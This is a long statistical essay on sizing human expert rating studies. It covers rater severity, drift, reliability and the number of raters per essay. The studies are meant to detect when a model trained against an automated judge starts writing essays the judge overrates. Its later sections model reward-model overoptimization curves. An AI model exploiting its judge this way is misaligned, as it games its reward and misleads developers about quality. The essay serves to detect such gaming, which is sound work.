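Suppose one pair of raters scores the early checkpoint and another pair scores the late one. The average severity of a pair has a variance of 0.091 / 2, so the difference between two pairs has a variance of 0.091. Severity alone therefore typically shifts the difference between the checkpoints by about 0.30 points, or 0.42 rating SDs, however many essays the raters read. With 393 essays per checkpoint and no true gap, about three quarters of such studies would find a significant difference if the analyst ignored severity. Larger panels reduce this error only slowly,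 and getting it down to 0.1 rating SDs would take 36 raters on each panel.

The 0.30 is very uncertain because it comes from only two people. If severity follows a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for its SD runs from about 0.13 points to more than the length of the whole scale. Differences of a similar size do appear in other data. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) collected scores for 141 literature reviews that graduate students had written in English as a second language. The three experts who did most of the scoring gave average scores of 7.0, 7.3 and 7.9 out of ten, with a typical SD of about 1. They didn't all read the same reviews, so some of that difference may reflect real differences in quality.

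The AP raters gave each text an overall score and separate scores for task completion, delivery and language use. Averaged over those three separate scores and all four tasks, the raters differed by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.42 for the overall score. This suggests that they mostly agreed on the separate aspects, but one of them was harsher when giving the overall score. A developer could remove much of this severity by calculating the overall score from the three separate scores with a fixed formula. However, experts could then no longer use the overall score to mark an essay down for faults the rubric leaves out, which are the faults that a model trained on the rubric is likely to develop.

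The balanced design is a better remedy. Every rater reads equal numbers of essays from each checkpoint, shuffled and unlabelled, so a rater's severity cancels when the checkpoints are compared. Raters should not be able to infer the checkpoint from file names or dates, because leniency towards only the late essays would not cancel.

Balancing doesn't cancel the raters' differing tastes. If their tastes in checkpoints varied as much as the AP raters' tastes in students, with a variance of 0.059, ten balanced raters would still leave an error of about 0.11 points in the difference between two checkpoints. That is 0.15 rating SDs, about twice the sampling error from 393 essays. Two checkpoints of one model presumably differ less in style than two students do, although heavy optimisation could change that. The raters' differing tastes are a good reason to divide the same number of ratings among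 a dozen people instead of three, however many people rate each essay.

### Raters who change their minds

Severity can also drift during a study. *iRULER* cites earlier work in which people's criteria shifted as they evaluated more outputs. Similarly, one of its own participants applied a home-made rubric to an essay, realised that the organisation criterion was also measuring grammar, and wanted to narrow it.

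Experts' scores can vary without drifting, which adds noise but doesn't favour early or late essays. One of the experts on the literature reviews accidentally scored the same review twice, four days apart. Five of the nine scores were identical, two went up by a point and two went down by a point, so the total did not change. Another expert wrote "Decent number of citations" three times, with scores of 6, 7 and 8.

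Drift does more harm when raters read the essays in checkpoint order. Suppose all the raters steadily become harsher, by 0.3 points over the whole study. If they read every early essay before any late one, the late essays lose 0.15 points relative to the early ones, which would look like a gap of about 0.2 rating SDs. Adding raters doesn't help, because they all drift together. If they read the essays in shuffled order, the same drift affects both checkpoints equally and adds only about 1.5% to the variance of the ratings.

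A developer who wants results during training can't shuffle in essays the model hasn't written yet. Each new batch should instead include some essays from the starting checkpoint, so that the developer always compares essays read in the same week. This requires extra ratings for every batch, but without them the developer can't tell a change in the raters from a change in the model.

### Why exam reliability is too optimistic

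Exams are meant to tell people apart, and even a group of 30 students will include strong and weak writers. Essays from neighbouring checkpoints come from nearly the same model, so they probably differ less in quality. With less real variation between essays, which statisticians call restriction of range, the same amount of rater noise makes up a larger share of the total variation in scores.

If the essay variance were 0.190, half the 0.379 for the AP stories, the noise variance would still be 0.127, because the raters would be no more consistent. Reliability would then fall from 0.75 to 0.190 / 0.317 = 0.60.

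A gap of a given number of points is easier to detect when essays are more alike, because their average depends less on which ones happen to be in the sample. Detecting a gap of 0.14 points, which is 0.2 rating SDs on the exam, takes 393 essays per checkpoint with the exam's essay variance and about 246 with half of it. But halving the essay variance also shrinks the rating SD from 0.71 to 0.56 points, so a gap of 0.2 rating SDs is then only 0.11 points and still takes 393 essays. A developer who uses figures from an exam should therefore take the noise variance from the exam but estimate the essay variance from the run itself. They should not reuse the exam's reliability, because it also depends on the spread of ability among the people who took the exam.

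Low reliability also distorts the conversion that puts the judge on the experts' scale by matching standard deviations (SDs). Noise makes single expert ratings more spread out than the quality they measure. If the judge's scores are steady, the conversion then exaggerates the judge's gain by a factor of 1/√reliability, which is 1.15 at a reliability of 0.75 and 1.29 at 0.60. In the invented run, SD matching gave the judge a gain of 1.0 expert points. Dividing by 1.15 or 1.29 lowers that gain to 0.87 or 0.77, and subtracting the experts' own gain of 0.4 leaves a gap of 0.47 or 0.37 instead of 0.6. The correction is to multiply the experts' SD by the square root of the reliability before matching. Regression doesn't need this correction, because noise in the ratings scatters the points around the line without changing its slope.

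The literature reviews came from a fairly uniform group of students, whose English scores were equivalent to an average of 7 on the nine-point IELTS test, with an SD of only 0.55. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between the three main experts with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most and is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was between 0.25 and 0.41 for the three pairs of experts. Yet 65% to 79% of their scores were within one point of each other, and the pair with the most near-matches had the lowest kappa.

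Both results are possible because most of the scores were close to the average. Two raters whose scores were unrelated, but had the same average and an SD of 1, would be within a point of each other about 71% of the time. The kappa values are for separate scores on nine criteria, and a rater's overall impression is often more stable. They may therefore slightly understate how reliable essay ratings are in general, but they are still far below 0.75.

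### Published agreement on AI-written texts

Most papers on AI writing report how well their raters agreed, but not in a form that suits a power calculation. The sample-size formula requires the essay variance and the noise variance. Reliability can replace both if the gap is measured in rating SDs, but a developer who wants an answer in points also needs the rating SD.

For *HoWToBench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with backgrounds in writing rate Chinese texts from 1 to 5. Nine language models each responded to 221 prompts, and two people rated each response. The paired ratings had a correlation of 0.87, which would make the reliability of a single rating higher than either of the AP figures.

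Raters would probably agree less closely in a training run. The nine models ranged from Llama 3.3 to DeepSeek-R1, so their texts probably varied more in quality than essays from one model would. Halving the variance in essay quality would reduce the correlation from 0.87 to 0.77. The five annotators who agreed best with the others also rechecked all the ratings. If the published correlation was calculated after that check, it overstates how closely two people agree when they rate independently.

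*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlation for a different benchmark with newer models. The number of annotators and the other agreement statistic are also the same, and the description is nearly word for word, so counting this as a second, independent result would be unwise. The paper includes part of the raters' instructions, which may help explain the high agreement. For texts that fill in a missing passage, a reference answer counts as 4 points, and any text with a listed fault, such as a factual error or pointless repetition, must get less than 3. Such rules make raters more consistent, but could also make them less likely to penalise new kinds of fault that aren't on the list.

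In *ESSAYBENCH* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), 14 annotators compared pairs of Chinese essays written by seven models. Three people judged each pair, giving 5,040 judgements. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several raters, was 0.469. If the annotators had two options and chose each equally often, two people judging the same pair would have agreed about 73% of the time. This gives some indication of how hard the choice was, but it doesn't measure how many points separate a good essay from a bad one.

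The highest figure comes from *iRULER*, in which two English tutors each scored 24 essays that people had revised, either alone or with detailed AI feedback. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was 0.96 for the total score (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 0.98). It was between 0.80 and 0.87 for the four separate criteria, and the interval for content ran from 0.55 to 0.95. Alpha is higher for the total partly because adding four scores together averages out some of the noise. The essays all started at a similar standard, but the finished versions probably varied a good deal because only some people had AI feedback.

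| Source | Statistic | Can it go into the formula? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues, human raters | Variance components | Yes, directly |
| Feng and colleagues, *HoWToBench* | Correlation, 0.87 | Yes, as reliability |
| Feng and colleagues, *HoWToBench* | Cohen's kappa, 0.71 | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa on preferences, 0.469 | No |
| *iRULER* | Krippendorff's alpha on total scores, 0.96 | Yes, but it counts severity as noise |
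| Wang and colleagues | Quadratic weighted kappa, 0.25 to 0.41 | Roughly, but it counts severity as noise |
| Wang and colleagues | Scores within one point, 65% to 79% | No |

Cohen's kappa is unsuitable because, in its usual form, it treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Alpha and weighted kappa account for the size of a disagreement, but they also fall when one rater is harsher than another. They therefore understate reliability for a balanced study, where differences in severity cancel out. For the AP stories, counting severity as noise would lower the reliability from 0.75 to 0.63.

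None of these figures comes from successive checkpoints of one model, so the best way to estimate reliability is a pilot in which two people score the same essays from the training run. If 100 such essays give a reliability of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.34 to 0.63. With two raters per essay, detecting a gap of 0.2 rating SDs would then take between 260 and 320 essays per checkpoint. That range is narrow enough to set a budget, so the pilot needn't be large.

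## More essays or more raters per essay: simulations from Google Research and others

A developer who can pay for 600 expert ratings per checkpoint could get one rating on each of 600 essays, three on each of 200 or ten on each of 60. Published advice on this choice seems contradictory. Korn and Welty (2026) warn in a Google Research blog post, *Building better AI benchmarks*, that one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often take more than ten. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, also from Google, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommend a single rater per item so that the budget covers as many items as possible.

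The studies behind this advice estimated different things. The gap test compares two averages, and using one rater per essay is almost always the cheapest way to estimate an average. More raters per essay are worth paying for when the goal is to assess individual essays or to measure how much experts disagree about an essay.

### The simulations that favour more raters

Korn and Welty's advice comes from simulations they ran with two computer scientists at the Rochester Institute of Technology. In the simulations, human raters and two imaginary models, A and B, respond to the same items. Model A's responses come from the same distribution as the humans', so it imitates them as well as possible, while model B's differ slightly. The simulator draws an equal number of responses per item from the humans and from each model, then tests whether A is significantly closer to the humans than B. By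 repeating this many times, the researchers can find the fewest responses needed to reliably show that A is closer, and the best way to divide them among items.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulates responses that are categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For each item, the simulator draws the probability of each category from a distribution fitted to real ratings, and mixes random noise into model B's probabilities. The researchers tried totals from 100 to 50,000 responses, with 1 to 500 per item.

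The best design depended mainly on how they measured closeness to the humans. Accuracy compares only the most common response to each item, while total variation compares the share of each response and so distinguishes a 9-to-1 vote from a 6-to-4 vote. The table shows the smallest total number of responses that reached significance with 30% noise, and the best number of responses per item at that total.

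| Data | Accuracy | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 in total, 1 per item | 1,000 in total, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 in total, 1 per item | 500 in total, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, with raters from 21 countries | 2,500 in total, 2 per item | 1,000 in total, 140 per item |

The case for more than ten raters comes largely from metrics that use the whole distribution of responses. When the metric was accuracy, one or two raters usually worked best, although 100 worked best on a set of tweets with twelve possible labels. The researchers have not tested the recommendations on newly collected ratings, which they say would exceed their lab's budget.

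The companion study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), is closer to essay rating because its responses are numbers. The simulator draws a mean and a standard deviation for each item from distributions fitted to one of seven datasets, then draws individual responses around that mean. For model B, it first moves each item's mean up or down by a random amount. The main metric is mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and the humans' mean response.

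On the toxicity data, with shifts of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest total to reach significance was 2,000 responses, 100 for each of 20 comments. Homan and colleagues conclude that even with 1,000 items, a study using this metric needs at least 25 raters per item. If that applied to essays, every sample size in the previous sections would be far too small.

### The translation study that favours more items

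Riley and colleagues used real ratings of machine translations. Professional translators marked the errors in each text, and a formula converted the errors into a score. Fifteen systems had translated the 181 documents into German, and 13 had translated them into Chinese. Three translators rated every version, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages.

The researchers drew many smaller studies from these ratings and checked whether pairs of studies agreed. Their measure, stable ranking probability, is the proportion of pairs in which every significant difference in the first study has the same direction in the second. This is strict because a single reversal makes the pair count as a failure.

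Studies that rated *n* documents once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many documents twice. The comparison stops at two raters because the data contain only three ratings per translation, but it includes variation in a system's performance from one document to the next, which matters for essays.

Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a related theorem in *Don't Label Twice*. To find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers, it is best to collect one noisy label for each of many examples instead of taking a majority vote on fewer examples. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that this result depends on a large enough budget and on particular assumptions about the comparison.

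In the translation data, results were also more stable when one rater scored all the systems' versions of a document. For German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without restriction, because a rater who dislikes a topic then marks down every system equally. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) also recommends comparing models on the same items. For essays, this means giving a rater the early and late essays on the same prompt, shuffled among others so that the pairing is not obvious. Pan and colleagues did the opposite in the essay-editing study, where no rater saw two versions from one trajectory. That was sensible for near-identical rewrites, but essays that two checkpoints write independently share less text.

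### Why averages are different

In the simulation by Homan and colleagues, model B rates some items too high and others too low. These shifts average zero, so B's overall mean is the same as model A's, apart from small effects at the ends of the scale. A test of means could not distinguish the two models with any number of items or raters. The equivalent in a training run would be a checkpoint that writes some essays better and others worse with no change on average, which the gap test isn't meant to detect.

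Mean absolute error can detect that a model's responses differ from the humans', but only with a precise average for each item. Suppose model B's responses to one comment are 0.1 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and single responses have an SD of 0.2. With one response from each model and one from a human, B's expected distance from the humans is 0.240. Model A's is 0.226, even though it imitates them perfectly, because two single responses usually differ by chance. The expected difference between the models is 0.014. With 100 responses each, A's distance falls to 0.023 and B's to 0.100. The extra responses reduce the noise and also make the expected difference more than five times larger, at 0.077.

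A difference in means doesn't grow in this way. If late essays are 0.4 points better than early ones on average, the expected difference in ratings is 0.4 whether each essay has one rater or ten. A second rating of the same essay only makes the estimate more precise, and rating a new essay instead improves precision more.

*Forest vs Tree* hints at the same distinction. With total variation as the metric and a total of 1,000 responses on the toxicity data, 120 responses per item gave the lowest p-value, but 5 per item gave the narrowest confidence interval. More responses per item made the measured difference larger but the estimate less precise. If the metric were a difference in means, more responses per item would only reduce precision.

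Homan and colleagues note that their simulator would need a different metric for generated text, based on the ratings each model's outputs receive. The gap test uses a difference in means as that metric, so the recommendation of 25 or 100 raters per item doesn't apply to it.

### The cheapest number of raters

The best number of raters per essay depends on the essay cost, which the developer pays once per essay, and the rating cost, which the developer pays each time an expert reads and scores an essay. With *m* raters per essay, *n* essays cost *n* × (essay cost + *m* × rating cost).

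In the sample-size formula, the number of essays needed is proportional to essay variance + noise variance / *m*. The total cost of detecting a given gap is therefore proportional to

(essay variance + noise variance / m) × (essay cost + m × rating cost)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, two of which don't involve *m*. One of the others, *m* × rating cost × essay variance, grows as raters are added. The other, essay cost × noise variance / *m*, shrinks. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which gives

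m = √(essay cost × noise variance / (rating cost × essay variance))

At the essay-editing study's wage of $25 an hour, a ten-minute rating costs about $4.17. If a language model writes an essay for five cents and the reliability is 0.5, the formula gives 0.11 raters per essay. Since every essay needs at least one rater, the best choice is one. At that reliability, a second rater would save money only if producing an essay cost more than $8.33, twice the cost of a rating. At the reliability of 0.75 from the AP Chinese stories, producing an essay would have to cost about six times as much as a rating.

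If a developer instead paid people $50 to write each essay, the formula would give about 3.5 raters per essay at a reliability of 0.5.

The next table applies the sample-size formula to a gap of 0.2 rating SDs at a reliability of 0.5. The last column shows the minimum detectable gap if the developer can afford only 393 ratings per checkpoint.

| Raters per essay | Essays per checkpoint | Ratings per checkpoint | Wages for two checkpoints | Minimum detectable gap with 393 ratings |
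| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 393 | 393 | $3,275 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 295 | 590 | $4,917 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 262 | 786 | $6,550 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 216 | 2,160 | $18,000 | 0.47 |

Using ten raters per essay reduces the sample by 177 essays per checkpoint, which saves about $9 in generation costs, but it requires 1,767 more ratings, which cost over $7,000.

Riley and colleagues caution that a task with a different pattern of noise might call for more ratings per item. But when essays are cheap to generate and the goal is to compare mean scores, noisier experts alone don't justify more raters per essay. Even at a reliability of 0.2, one rater per essay requires the fewest ratings, at 393 per checkpoint compared with 552 for three raters. The gap is smaller than at a reliability of 0.5.

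### When a second rater is worth paying for

The calculation assumes that more essays are available, which isn't true if a developer has deleted an early checkpoint and kept only 100 of its essays. With 100 essays per checkpoint and a reliability of 0.5, the minimum detectable gap is 0.40 with one rater per essay, 0.32 with three and 0.29 with ten. Adding more raters could not reduce it below 0.28.

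*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar limit for a multiple-choice exam for language models. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add new questions first. Once all 200 available questions had been used, the error stopped falling under a strategy of only adding questions, and the better plan was to vary the wording of the prompt.

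A fixed set of essay prompts has the same effect if the developer has only one essay per prompt. If the model is still available, it can write another essay on the same prompt. Rating the new essay is usually better than rating the first one again, because it averages out variation between the model's attempts as well as the rater's noise.

A developer also needs several ratings per essay to find out whether an essay divides experts. Optimisation might produce a style that some experts love and others hate, with no change in the average rating. With one rating per essay, a wide spread of ratings could mean either that the experts disagree or that the essays vary in quality. The Google Research simulations are useful for this kind of question.

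Spreading ratings over more essays may work better than putting many raters on a few. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tried to predict how groups of people would label emotions. In all three datasets, a second additional vote on an item reduced the prediction error less than half as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them significantly.

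Extra raters are most clearly worthwhile for decisions about single essays. A developer who finds a gap will want to read the essays that the judge overrated most, to see what the model is exploiting. At a reliability of 0.5, essays that one expert rates two points below average are on average only about one point below, because many of the lowest ratings were low by chance. Some of the essays that seem overrated will be decent ones that got a harsh rater. Two more ratings on each of the 30 most suspicious essays would cost $250 and raise the reliability of each essay's average rating from 0.5 to 0.75. Reaching 0.9 would take nine raters per essay.

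The developer should not use the extra ratings in the gap estimate as if those essays had been chosen at random. The essays' first ratings were unusually low, so replacing those ratings with averages would raise the checkpoint's mean.

### A small double-rated subset

For the same reason, one rating per essay isn't enough to estimate how reliable the ratings are. Having a second rater score a small random subset of the essays separates rating noise from differences between essays at little cost.

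With a budget of 393 ratings per checkpoint, experts could read 343 essays from each and give 50 of them a second rating. At a reliability of 0.5, the minimum detectable gap would rise only from 0.20 to 0.21. The two checkpoints together would supply 100 double-rated essays, as many as the pilot suggested in the previous section. These essays would also come from both ends of the run, whereas a pilot might have to use early essays only.

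SD matching and estimates of how well the judge tracks human quality both require the reliability, but the gap test doesn't. Noise in single expert ratings lowers their correlation with the judge, so a developer who doesn't know the reliability can't tell whether a low correlation comes from a poor judge or from noisy ratings. For example, a correlation of 0.5 with single ratings implies one of 0.71 with human quality if the reliability is 0.5, but only 0.58 if it is 0.75.

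Choosing the subset at random before anyone rates an essay avoids the selection problem described above. The pairs of raters should also rotate, as they did for the German translations, so that each person shares essays with several others. If two people share essays only with each other and they disagree, the data can't show which of them differs from the other raters. Fifty pairs per checkpoint are enough to detect a collapse in agreement over the run, but too few to detect a modest change in reliability.

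### How many different people

With one rating per essay, 786 essays could be divided among three experts or among forty. A balanced design cancels out differences in how severely the experts rate, but not their preferences for one checkpoint's style.

Card and colleagues included these preferences in their simulations, using estimates from several large sets of human ratings. They recommend more workers per item. In their less noisy scenario, with 100 items, an experiment needs at least ten ratings per item to detect a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, every simulated worker rates every item, so adding workers per item also increases the total number of people and ratings in the study.

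Their published variance estimates make it possible to separate these effects. The table below uses the noisier scenario, with 300 ratings per system. In every design, each rater reads both systems' outputs for the same items.

| Raters in total | Raters per item | Items | Minimum detectable difference, 0–1 scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 100 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 1 | 300 | 0.189 |
| 30 | 3 | 100 | 0.091 |
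| 30 | 1 | 300 | 0.085 |

Spreading the same number of ratings across thirty raters instead of three cuts the minimum detectable difference by more than half. Tripling the number of items has little effect by comparison, because with three raters, their preferences account for over 85% of the variance. The recommendation to use more raters is right, but they don't need to read the same items.

The number of raters also limits how small a difference a study can detect, however many essays they rate. With a dozen raters and unlimited essays, the minimum detectable difference would be 0.032 in the quieter scenario and 0.089 in the noisier one, or 0.29 and 0.80 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If the rating SD is 1.5 points, as assumed for the essay-editing study, 0.29 points is about 0.2 SDs, so a dozen raters would be barely enough to detect a gap of 0.2 SDs even in the quieter scenario. The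 people in these datasets compared different systems, and preferences between two checkpoints of one model may be weaker.

Ignoring raters' preferences also produces false alarms. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had 60 people rate news summaries for coherence and repetition. They fitted a model to the ratings and used it to simulate studies in which all the summarising systems were equally good. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three judgements per summary. A significance test should have given a false alarm in 5% of these studies. Standard tests did so in about 40% when the same three people made all the judgements, and still in about 8% when 60 people shared them.

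The tests fail because they treat every judgement as independent evidence. If two of three raters happen to prefer one system's style, that preference shows up in hundreds of ratings and looks like a consistent difference in quality. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes the same mistake in psychology, where researchers often generalise to new participants but forget that the words or faces they use are also a sample.

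Steen and Markert recommend a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much raters vary in severity and in their preferences between systems. They also suggest averaging ratings within independent groups before running a simpler test. If every expert reads a separate set of prompts, the analyst can subtract each expert's mean rating for the early essays from their mean for the late ones. A test on those differences has one data point per expert. With three experts it would have almost no power, which is appropriate because three people can establish little about experts in general.

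Their simulations also support rating each text once. For the same number of judgements, giving every rater different documents always yielded more statistical power than having several raters judge the same ones. Few published studies report enough detail to check how they assigned texts to raters. Of the 95 evaluations of summaries that Steen and Markert surveyed, only 26 described this fully.

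The Chinese translations in the study by Riley and colleagues are an exception to the case for more raters, because system rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the rating. Those raters often disagreed about individual documents but largely agreed on which systems were better overall, so it mattered less whose preferences the study included. In the German data, rankings were more stable when raters divided the work equally, and Riley and colleagues recommend this as the default.

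Some of the Google Research group have since revised their simulations to account for raters who read many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real ratings, including those of 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters had read. With a total of 1,000 ratings, 40 raters per conversation gave the best result for mean absolute error when new raters were drawn for each conversation, as the earlier simulations effectively did. That number rose to 100 when one group of raters was drawn for all the conversations.

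They conclude that datasets should have more raters per item. In the conversation data, though, everyone in the group reads every conversation, so adding raters per conversation also adds raters overall, and the two effects can't be separated. Their toxicity data are more informative because different people rated separate batches of 20 comments. Accounting for the batches raised the total needed for accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500, but one rater per comment remained the best choice. The larger total covers 125 batches instead of 25, so it includes more people, but no two of them rate the same comment.

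If each expert needs an hour of paid training at $25, recruiting 40 experts instead of 12 adds $700 to the $3,275 in wages for single ratings at two checkpoints. That is less than half of what a second rater for every essay would add at the same power. Having 40 experts also reduces the error from raters' preferences by 45%.

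## How the gap grows and which checkpoints to rate: curves from synthetic judges

The sample sizes so far assume a gap of a given size. In a real run the gap starts at zero and grows, so the number of ratings needed depends on which checkpoint the experts rate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the standard account of this growth in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They measured it without human raters. Human labels would have cost too much, they explain, because the effects are small, estimating preference rates accurately takes many labels, and fitting a curve requires measurements at many points.

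### A reward model in place of the experts

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, the "gold model", in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and they then trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences. The smaller models correspond to the judge in an essay run, and the gold model's score corresponds to quality as rated by people.

They optimised against the smaller models in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes *n* answers to each prompt and the highest-scoring one is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured how much they had optimised by the KL distance from the starting model, which for best-of-n selection is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a distance of about 6 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about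 10.

With *d* for the square root of the KL distance, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n selection: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

In the first formula, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how strongly the curve bends downwards. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, but the first, chosen using data up to *n* = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The second has an infinite slope at the start, so they think it probably fails there.

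The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much messier. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", the best of 100 was about a tornado, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole answer slightly above the correct answer, "A sponge", so it is an imperfect substitute for an expert.

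Gao and colleagues link α and β to different kinds of error. Selecting answers with a noisy judge produces a shortfall, which they treat as part of what determines α. The regression conversion removes this shortfall from the gap. Heavier optimisation also produces answers unlike those the judge learned from, and the judge's scores stop tracking quality on them. They attribute β mostly to this second error, which the conversion leaves in the gap.

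### The gap comes long before the fall

Under the best-of-n formula, human quality peaks at *d\** = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, or β*d\**². (The original paper's caption for its predicted peak scores prints α/2β, which is the position of the peak and not its height.) Rewriting the formula around the peak gives

gain = βd*² − β(d − d*)²

The fall from the peak is therefore β(*d* − *d\**)². The number of essays needed to detect this fall is inversely proportional to its square, and so to the fourth power of the distance past the peak. A checkpoint half as far past the peak needs 16 times as many essays.

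If the judge's gain, converted to the experts' scale, keeps its initial slope, it equals α*d*, and subtracting the human gain leaves a gap of β*d*². The gap follows the same curve as the fall in human quality after the peak, but starts at the beginning of the run. When human quality peaks, the gap is as large as the whole human gain.

The next table assumes that human quality peaks at a gain of 0.5 rating SDs and that one expert reads each essay, so *V* = 2. To make the distances concrete, it also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the judge's scores and expert ratings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that optimisation within a KL distance *K* can raise a normally distributed score by at most √(2*K*) SDs. If the judge's score rises at about that rate and the experts' ratings rise half as fast, the peak comes at 2 nats, which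 is about the distance reached by choosing the best of 19 essays.

| Distance *d*, with the peak at 1 | Best of | Human gain | Gap | Essays per checkpoint to detect the gap | Essays per checkpoint to detect the fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 1,005 | – |
| 0.75 | 7 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 199 | – |
| 1 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 63 | – |
| 1.25 | 61 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 26 | 16,077 |
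| 1.5 | 244 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 13 | 1,005 |
| 2 | 8,100 | 0 | 2.00 | 4 | 63 |

At 1.25 times the peak distance, detecting the fall would cost about $134,000 at the essay-editing study's wages, compared with roughly $220 for detecting the gap. The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the sample-size formula is unreliable for a handful of essays. The decline test, which checks whether the essays have become worse than the starting model's, can't detect a decline until the run has passed twice the peak distance, or four times the KL distance at the peak.

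The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a developer who only wants a good checkpoint can pick any between 0.75 and 1.25 times the peak distance and be within about 0.03 rating SDs of the best. But the flatness also means that a run has to go well past its peak before a study of affordable size can show that quality has declined.

If the formula holds, comparing the experts' gain with the judge's can show whether a run has passed its peak. The experts' gain is exactly half of the judge's converted gain at the peak and less than half beyond it. In the invented run, regression converted the judge's gain to 0.5 and the experts' gain was 0.4, which would put the run at 40% of the distance to its peak. At 1.5 times the peak distance, testing whether the experts' gain is below half of the judge's would take about 206 essays per checkpoint, allowing for error in the regression slope, compared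 with 1,005 to detect the fall in quality directly. However, a significant result would show that quality had started to fall only if the curve had this shape.

### What the gap test assumes about the judge

The estimate of 63 essays at the peak depends on how the developer converts the judge's scores. It requires the judge's converted gain to start with the same slope as human quality, which should be the case after regression. After SD matching, the gap at the peak would be 1.5 rating SDs instead of 0.5, and two thirds of it would be there even if the human quality curve never bent downwards. Gao and colleagues used a correction closer to regression, rescaling their smaller reward models to predict the gold model's preferences on held-out answers.

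The calculation also assumes that the judge's converted gain is linear in *d*. In the synthetic experiments, it was slightly curved for best-of-n selection, and Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for it. If the judge's curve bends a quarter as much as the human curve, the gap at the peak shrinks to 0.375 and takes 112 essays per checkpoint to detect. If both curves bend equally, there is no gap, even if the essays are bad.

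At the peak in the table, the judge's score has risen by two of its own SDs, compared with one in the first section's example. This doubles the effect of any error in the regression slope. If the same starting essays supply both the baseline and the regression line, *V* increases from 2 to 5 and the requirement increases from 63 essays per checkpoint to 157. At 1.5 times the peak distance, the requirement increases from 13 essays to 55, still far below the 1,005 needed to detect the fall.

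It helps to rate more essays from the start than from the end. At the peak, 189 starting essays and 95 later ones work as well as 157 from each, and the developer can reuse the starting essays as the baseline for every later checkpoint. More ratings won't help, though, if the relation stops being linear at high scores. Only about four of 157 ordinary starting essays would score at least two SDs above the judge's average, so they provide little evidence about the relation in the range where the optimised essays score.

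### Reinforcement learning bends more slowly

The fall is even harder to detect under the reinforcement-learning formula, because just past the peak it is about half as deep as under the best-of-n formula. If *x* is the distance as a multiple of the peak distance, the human gain is the peak gain times *x*(1 − log *x*). For a peak gain of 0.5 rating SDs, detecting the fall takes about 75,000 essays per checkpoint at 1.25 times the peak distance, 5,365 at 1.5 times and 421 at twice. Human-rated quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

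The size of the gap is less certain, because the formula's initial slope is infinite and can't define a useful straight line for the judge's scores. A developer could instead take the slope from an early checkpoint. If that checkpoint is a quarter of the way to the peak, the gap at the peak is 1.4 times the human gain; if it is a tenth of the way, the gap is 2.3 times the gain. If the slope were measured without error, detecting these gaps would take 33 and 12 essays per checkpoint, so the gap is again detectable well before the fall.

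The two formulas may not describe different processes. *Direct alignment* methods train a model on preferences without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to their win rates, with GPT-4 as the gold judge. A quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fits about as well. A developer should probably plan for the slower fall.

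KL distances aren't comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement, so a peak at 2 nats for the best of 19 essays doesn't mean that training should stop at 2 nats. In Gao and colleagues' results, the two methods' curves look much more alike when plotted against the gain in the judge's own score.

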